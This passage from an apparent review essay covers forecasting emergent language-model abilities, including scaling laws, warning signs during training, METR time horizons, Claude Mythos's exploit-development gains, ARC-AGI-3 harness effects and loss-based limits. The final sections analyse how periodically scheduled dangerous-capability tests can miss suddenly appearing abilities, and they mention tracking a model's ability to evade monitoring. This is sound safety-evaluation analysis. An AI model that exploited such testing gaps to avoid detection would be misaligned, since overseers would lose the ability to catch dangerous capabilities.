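To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and its training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions.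 Accuracy was even less closely correlated with compute.

The Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. So a continuous metric can remove a visible jump without making the score easier to predict. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change whether the model gets a question right, even if the total given to wrong options stays the same.

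One possible remedy is to forecast the probability of every option on every question separately. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, which gives some hope that this could work. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues left the forecasting to future work. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler correction, an intermediate loss that takes wrong answers into account. It raised the prediction error on MMLU from about 1% to about 20%, though it lowered the error on some other tasks.

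The same difficulty applies to minimal pairs. A forecast that "The cats annoy Tim" will become more probable isn't enough to predict whether a model will assign it a higher probability than "The cats annoys Tim", since both sentences may become more probable as the model learns the words.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Snell and colleagues use a different kind of evidence from models that still perform at chance. They fine-tune such a model, training it briefly on examples of the task, and test whether it then succeeds. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They measure this shift with different numbers of examples, then extrapolate to predict how strong a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

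They describe accuracy as a flat line followed by a slope:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's general loss, B is the score for guessing and E is the loss at which improvement begins. With D examples for fine-tuning, they assume that

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Suppose α = 1 and improvement begins at a loss of 2.4 with 4,000 examples, 2.3 with 1,000 and 2.2 with 250. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the loss at which improvement begins falls by 0.1. To estimate the loss at which a model could do the task from a prompt with five examples, Snell and colleagues would set D to 5, which gives about 1.92.

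They fitted the formula to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA's 3-billion-parameter model, then compared the predictions with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the loss at which improvement began. By leaving out the later checkpoints, they also measured how far ahead the method could predict:

| Task | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the strongest model used for the forecast |
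|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are acceptable English) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This is the most direct test of emergence prediction, and it includes a grammatical task. But a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models shows that an error of 0.1 in loss could change the predicted model size by a factor of two or more. Snell and colleagues predicted that performance on APPS, a difficult programming test, would begin to improve at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because the series had no larger model.

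The GSM8K predictions were slightly less clean than the table suggests. Three of the checkpoints used in the fit had already begun to improve, though all scored below 3%. When Snell and colleagues removed later checkpoints, one prediction also failed even though predictions using more and fewer checkpoints succeeded.

Nobody knows why fine-tuning shifts the point at which an ability appears. It may speed up the formation of a new mechanism or reveal one that the model already had. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for abilities that combine many skills, such as those of AI agents. The method also needs examples of the ability, so it cannot predict one that nobody has thought to test.

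### Measuring very low success rates

A small model that seems to fail completely may succeed once in 10,000 attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure such rates with a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They usually set r to 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 attempts.

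From the scaling law for loss, they derive a formula for the success rate of a model with N parameters:

success rate = exp(−c · N^(−α))

On this formula, the logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in size. In these invented results, it shrinks to 60% of its previous value each time:

| Parameters | Success rate | Expected successes on 100 questions, one attempt each |
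|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 8.3% | 8.3 |

An ordinary test would probably give the first two models a score of zero and miss the hundredfold improvement between them.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the performance of one with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four predictions. A second series of models gave a prediction error of about 3% on the same test, and the prediction error on guessing films from emoji was 19%. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one, so the predictions required little extrapolation.

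The method cannot easily handle multiple-choice tests, since a model that guesses among four options already succeeds 25% of the time. A more fundamental problem appeared in tests on eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from their prompts. On five of the tasks, success rates rose increasingly faster than the formula. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely to show whether the same thing happened. Hu and colleagues could fit these curves afterwards but did not predict them.

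They suggest that a model may have several mechanisms for the same task, each improving at its own rate. The mechanism that works best in a small model may then differ from the one that takes over in a large model. Their curves fit this explanation, but they did not look for the mechanisms. If this explanation is right, measuring small models more precisely will not solve the problem, because small models succeed through a different mechanism than large ones do.

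Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later tested predictions over a much wider range of compute in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia checkpoints to predict the 12-billion-parameter model's success on two sets of mathematics problems, measured as the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. On the school mathematics problems, predictions from compute were reliable only when the strongest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, it needed about a thirtieth.

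They also tried predicting success from the probability that a model gives to a written reference solution. The formula's constants settled even when it was fitted only to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. This is encouraging for long-range forecasts, but the predictions were no more accurate overall. A forecaster would also have to predict the probability that the larger model will give to the reference solution.

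*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between 1 and 100 attempts per problem to estimate a model's success over as many as 1,000. This reduces the sampling needed to measure rare behaviour, but it does not predict the abilities of a larger model.

### Internal warning signs

All these methods extrapolate scores or losses. Another approach is to watch for a structure that forms inside the model before the ability appears. Syntactic attention in BERT is a candidate, but it jumps only shortly before grammar improves, and the formula for locating a break needs scores from after the break, which shortens the warning further. Chen and colleagues could also track syntactic attention only because linguists had already described the relations to look for.

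In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested the previous-token head, which an induction head depends on, as a warning sign that a model would learn to copy, measuring how early the sign came and how often it was wrong. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A formula based on training settings would predict the same step for all 30, but the previous-token head predicted the order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to onset.

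A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. The jump was already under way by then. Correlation alone is therefore a poor measure of a forecast, because a rule can rank runs perfectly by detecting each jump as it happens.

Howe also trained models that could not learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off an alarm. But in another artificial language, knowing the previous token was useful even without repetition. There, previous-token heads formed in all ten runs that could not learn to copy, so the rule gave a false alarm each time. Requiring early signs of copying behaviour at the same time removed the false alarms. UAS could mislead forecasters in a similar way, since it can rise when heads merely attend to neighbouring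 words.

Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the warning about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the onset of copying. For an alarm at step 10,000, the predicted onset would be about step 11,900, and Howe's range would run from 11,100 to 13,600. In a final test at a new learning rate, copying began within the predicted range in all five runs.

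This is strong evidence that individual runs can give useful warnings, but only for one ability in small models. The public checkpoints of larger models are too far apart to measure well how early the warning comes. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head was present at 1 billion tokens and copying was not, but the next checkpoint Howe used was at 21 billion.

### Can unsupervised methods find the warning signs?

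An unsupervised method would look for signs of a coming change without needing a linguist's description or a known mechanism to identify which structure to track. Howe tried one on grokking, using only general properties of the networks' internal states. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs. It raised false alarms, and it had mostly detected the experimental changes Howe had made to shift the timing of grokking.

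*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a related signal, spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a network's internal states spread over different directions. It falls as the states concentrate in a few directions. The study links this fall to grokking in small networks, but does not claim that it accompanies every case. POLCA and the local learning coefficient can also reveal changes that nobody specified in advance, but researchers have mainly used them to analyse finished training runs.

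Even a reliable unsupervised warning signal could show only that a network is about to change, not whether the change will bring better grammar, a new way to copy text or something harmful. Researchers would still have to work out which ability to test.

### Forecasting a probability of success

If chance decides whether a run learns an ability, a forecast of the average score may not match any actual run. A more useful forecast would give the probability of each outcome, such as a 70% chance of scoring about 90% and a 30% chance of scoring about 2%. Such forecasts are based on the gradual change in success rates that Zhao and colleagues found.

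Estimating a success rate takes many runs. If five of ten runs succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Training each of Bhagia and colleagues' 16 small models with ten seeds would take about a tenth of the compute of their two large models, and using 100 seeds would take about as much compute as the large models.

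Even 100 training runs of a small model may not provide enough information to predict an ability in a larger one. If the small model's true success rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that all 100 runs will fail. If the model is below the minimum capacity for the task, every run will fail. Even when some runs succeed, the forecaster must assume a shape for the curve of success rate against model size to extrapolate to a larger model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses ten seeds per model size, which is too few to determine this curve precisely.

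Training the large model with several seeds would multiply the cost by the number of seeds, and developers usually train it only once. One run is not enough to check a 70% forecast for a single ability. It could be used to check many forecasts at once, since about 70 of 100 abilities with a 70% chance should appear. But this works only if the abilities appear fairly independently of one another, and random variation in a single run may help or hinder many related abilities together.

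### Predicting, intervening and designing

In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues rank three things that an understanding of training should make possible. The first is to predict a model's properties before training finishes, and ideally before it begins. The second is to intervene when a run is heading towards a bad result. The third is to choose a model's properties in advance and design a training procedure that reliably produces them. In their conference abstract, they call this ranking a "hierarchy of scientific maturity" and place scaling laws for loss at the first level.

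The forecasting methods all belong at that level too. Developers can use fits that predict scores from loss, fine-tuning and repeated sampling to forecast an ability before a large run begins. An internal warning sign comes later, but while developers can still change the run, so it could support the second level.

Chen and colleagues intervened in BERT's training by penalizing syntactic attention, which changed both when and how well the model learned grammar. This does not fully reach the second level, because its purpose was to test a cause rather than fix a failing run. The closest example of design is in question formation, where Qin and colleagues found mixtures of sentences that made small models reliably learn the hierarchical rule. Nothing comparable exists for most properties of large models. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in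 each profession in proportion to their share of its workers. Matching that share in the training data is not enough, and nobody knows what share would be enough.

Each level is supposed to require everything the previous one does, but the grammar experiments fit this only loosely. Qin and colleagues could choose training data that led models to learn the hierarchical rule, but they could not predict which runs would learn it from a more ambiguous mixture. Researchers can sometimes make an outcome reliable by removing what makes it unpredictable, without learning to forecast it.

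Biderman and colleagues stress that the three abilities are also only signs of understanding, since someone could predict a result by fitting a curve without knowing its cause. For example, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well language models forecast training runs from the runs' settings. After training on fewer than 1,000 recorded runs, a model with 2 billion parameters matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at predicting loss curves. Such a forecaster can be useful without giving an explanation that a person could check.

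This supports one of the main objections to the programme, that AI systems could automate the research and produce better models without a theory that people understand. Biderman and colleagues reply that this would speed up development but leave its failures just as poorly understood. The forecasting results give their reply some support, because the language models were much worse at predicting failed runs and the reward curves from reinforcement learning. But researchers also publish these less often, and more records might close the gap, so the gap is not clear evidence that forecasting requires a theory.

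Another objection is that engineering already works, since developers can test a model, fix its faults and train a better one. Biderman and colleagues agree that this has worked, but argue that fixes found at one scale often fail at the next. The 39% figure from Lourie and colleagues suggests that this problem is real, but doesn't show that a theory of training would solve it.

Some sceptics doubt that such a theory is possible, because networks are too complex and training depends on chance. Biderman and colleagues answer that genetics and thermodynamics also deal with random processes, and that an approximate theory can still be useful. Induction heads appear at a consistent point in training, which supports their argument. A harder, practical problem is that the developer of a very large model may have only one training run, whereas genetics and thermodynamics can draw on huge numbers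 of repeated observations.

A fourth objection, from people who work on safety, is that models already in use need protection now, even if nobody understands how their faults arose. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary and want to supplement them. The remaining disagreement is about how to divide money and computing time, because studying training scientifically requires repeated runs, which compete with work on models already in use.

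## How predictable the abilities of frontier models have been

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss and some of its programming ability before training ended. It predicted the loss on internal code excluded from the training data by fitting a power law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from the programming test HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Both predictions were close. For the HumanEval prediction, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The main error was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

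The coding forecast concerned problems that smaller models could sometimes solve, so it did not require predicting an ability from models that had none. OpenAI also described a test in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, so extrapolating the trend would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4, which did very well.

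### A steady trend in the length of tasks

For later models, much of the public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time that human experts typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits an S-curve to each model's successes and failures, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One can write such a curve as

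probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 8 hours and β = 1, a model succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks.

The horizon averages over many tasks and attempts, so it can hide jumps in particular skills. Suppose one model succeeds in half of its attempts at each of ten eight-hour tasks, while another always succeeds at five of them and always fails at the rest. Both have a time horizon of about eight hours. If the second model suddenly learned one more task, its success rate at that length would rise only from 50% to 60%. A smooth trend in the horizon is therefore compatible with progress being the sum of many small jumps, but it is not evidence for that.

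*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

This trend has been harder to extrapolate than its smoothness might suggest, because its slope has changed. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that rate would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had already estimated a shorter doubling time of 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement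 learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, might produce a much bigger jump that year, but it did not.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. The 27 hours reported in November are close to the original guess, but the comparison is inexact because the tasks had changed.

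The individual estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the version it introduced in January. The trend is more certain, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

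That reasoning fails if the error depends on the length of the task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, required a much larger improvement. The horizon is a continuous measure, but it can still jump because its scale is human time.

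METR's trend is also plotted against release dates rather than compute or loss. Developers may change a model's size, training text, reinforcement learning and tools from one release to the next, and the trend combines the effects of all these changes. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the recent speed of progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the correct ones. Models do less well on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

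A forecast of the time horizon is thus not a forecast of how well models will do ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% reliability with OpenAI's figures for its own research work and found that the horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the two sources define a task, but it is large enough to matter to anyone who uses the trend to predict when work will be automated.

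AI may itself be changing how fast capabilities advance. METR examined this possibility at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check these conclusions closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

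### A model ahead of the trend in hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too capable at hacking for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

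The index mostly measures exploit development, which means finding a way to take advantage of a known flaw. Strict scoring explains little of the rise, because the model improved greatly both on ExploitGym, which gives credit only for running arbitrary code on the target, and on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each of 16 steps towards that goal. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Epoch AI could not include this result in its index because the institute had not published the model's average performance on Cooling Tower.

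Several older benchmarks initially hid Mythos's improvement over GPT-5.5 because both models scored close to the maximum. Some testers had also used an early checkpoint of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version released in April was much better. If the two checkpoints have the same number of parameters, as checkpoints of one model normally do, later training accounts for the difference.

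Size may still explain why Mythos as a whole was ahead of schedule. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model fits the trend given its size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was itself a break. If so, forecasters could have predicted much of the advance from the planned size, but not by extrapolating from dates. Testing this would require models of different sizes trained in the same way, which outsiders do not have.

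The evidence is weaker for finding new flaws. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so part of the rise may come from more searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily inspected code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

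"Seven months ahead" also depends on the scale of the index. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that the Celsius scale does. A trend that is straight on one index could curve upwards on another that ranks the models identically, and the same model would then be closer to the trend. Exploit development would still have improved, but the size of the jump is less certain than the interval suggests.

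### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small, unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

The setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the games. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves its internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two for the previous version of Astra, released in September, at different settings for how much the model reasons:

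| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model could therefore score from 38.6% to 99.9%, a range wider than many of the jumps that researchers have tried to explain by scale. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the top score to the setup. The setup does explain the last 37 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%, but the score also rose from under 1% to 62.7% on the standard setup, so most of the change since March must have another cause.

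Size is unlikely to be the whole cause of Astra's result. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. Such a system can be specialised for the contest, so its score is weak evidence of general ability, but it shows that high scores don't require a frontier model. Training is a plausible cause of Astra's result. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each game into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state, and reinforcement learning may reward habits of this kind. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same base model with and without that training, which would settle the question.

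The role of chance is equally hard to assess, because each frontier model is normally trained only once. Zhao and colleagues needed up to 250 seeds per model size to distinguish a change in the success rate from a lucky run. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 is too large to be noise in the test, but nobody can tell whether Astra trained with a different seed would have made the same jump at the same time.

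### Loss as a yardstick for limits on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting AI development based partly on loss, the first quantity in the field that could be predicted. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI comes mostly from training better predictors of text, and that developers should therefore compare models by perplexity, the exponential of loss. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

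OpenAI published its models' losses on internal code, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives two of them. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7) and about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token had risen only from 37% to 47%. OpenAI could link the mathematical ability to a loss of 0.76 because it had already seen the ability appear. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale.

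The losses also moved very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, before falling again from GPT-5.3 onwards. Abilities improved a great deal in those years, mainly through training that came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This is the main objection in Anthropic's reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. The comparison uses Anthropic's internal index of general ability:

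| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3's | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), points out that a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had similar scores, but their models differed only in size and amount of pretraining. The table shows how far models can depart from that pattern once developers add another stage of training.

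Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave untouched. For 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, Ivanov fitted the equation

ability = a + b · log(perplexity) + c · (release date)

The last term gives the yearly gain among models of equal perplexity. This was 6.9 points, or 52% (confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points gained each year by the best public models overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore roughly halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because developers under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning than they did when these models were made. Kaplan adds that this shift could itself be dangerous, since reinforcement learning can teach models behavior that nobody intended.

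Loss is also easy to distort. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 90. The loss per token is 0.90 if its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces 100 tokens, but 1.00 if it produces 90, even though the model assigns the passage the same probability. Ivanov corrected for this. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot yet compare their figures directly because each uses its own private code. A developer could also raise the loss on purpose. In Ivanov's example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but may be as capable as any other. Kaplan therefore proposes tracking loss together with a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and its effect on the speed of AI research.

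Studies of small pretrained models, including those on grammar and copying, can show how an ability forms while a network learns to predict text. Because these studies do not cover reinforcement learning or tool use, they cannot establish whether abilities trained by reward form suddenly, or how soon a model will use a new tool well.

### Tests at fixed intervals

Developers state in their safety frameworks when they will test a model for dangerous abilities. The first versions tied the tests to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests at every doubling. Anthropic's policy of the same year called for them at every fourfold increase and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. All three companies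 have since revised their frameworks.

Testing a model at each fourfold increase in training compute works well if a dangerous ability grows gradually, because a test will find a weak form of it before the strong one arrives. If the ability appears suddenly, the previous test may have found nothing. The interval can also span three quarters of a single training run, since a model tested at a quarter of the run's compute isn't tested again until the end.

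The experiments on copying give a sense of how easily periodic tests could miss a warning. Howe's alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the onset of the ability. If tests fall at random points on a logarithmic scale of compute, the chance that one lands between the alarm and the onset is ln(1/0.84) / ln(r), where r is the growth in compute between tests:

| Growth between tests | Share of a run since the previous test | Chance that a test catches the warning |
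|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 4 times | 75% | 13% |
| 6 times | 83% | 10% |

Howe's networks were tiny, and the warning before another ability appears could be much longer or absent. But the calculation suggests that a developer who relies on internal warning signs should monitor them continuously. This takes little compute for a measure like an attention score, but a lot for a full set of hacking tests.

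Intervals set in calendar time cover reinforcement learning better because they do not depend on compute. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. A developer could allow for that growth by acting before a model reaches a dangerous level. However, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, so a margin of six months' expected progress would have been too small.

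Neither kind of interval accounts for changes in a model's setup. On ARC-AGI-3, a change of setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score at medium effort from 38.6% to 98.4% with no further training. A schedule based on compute would not trigger a new test after such a change, and users can build better setups long after a model's release. Developers therefore need to test with the best setups available and repeat the tests when better ones appear.
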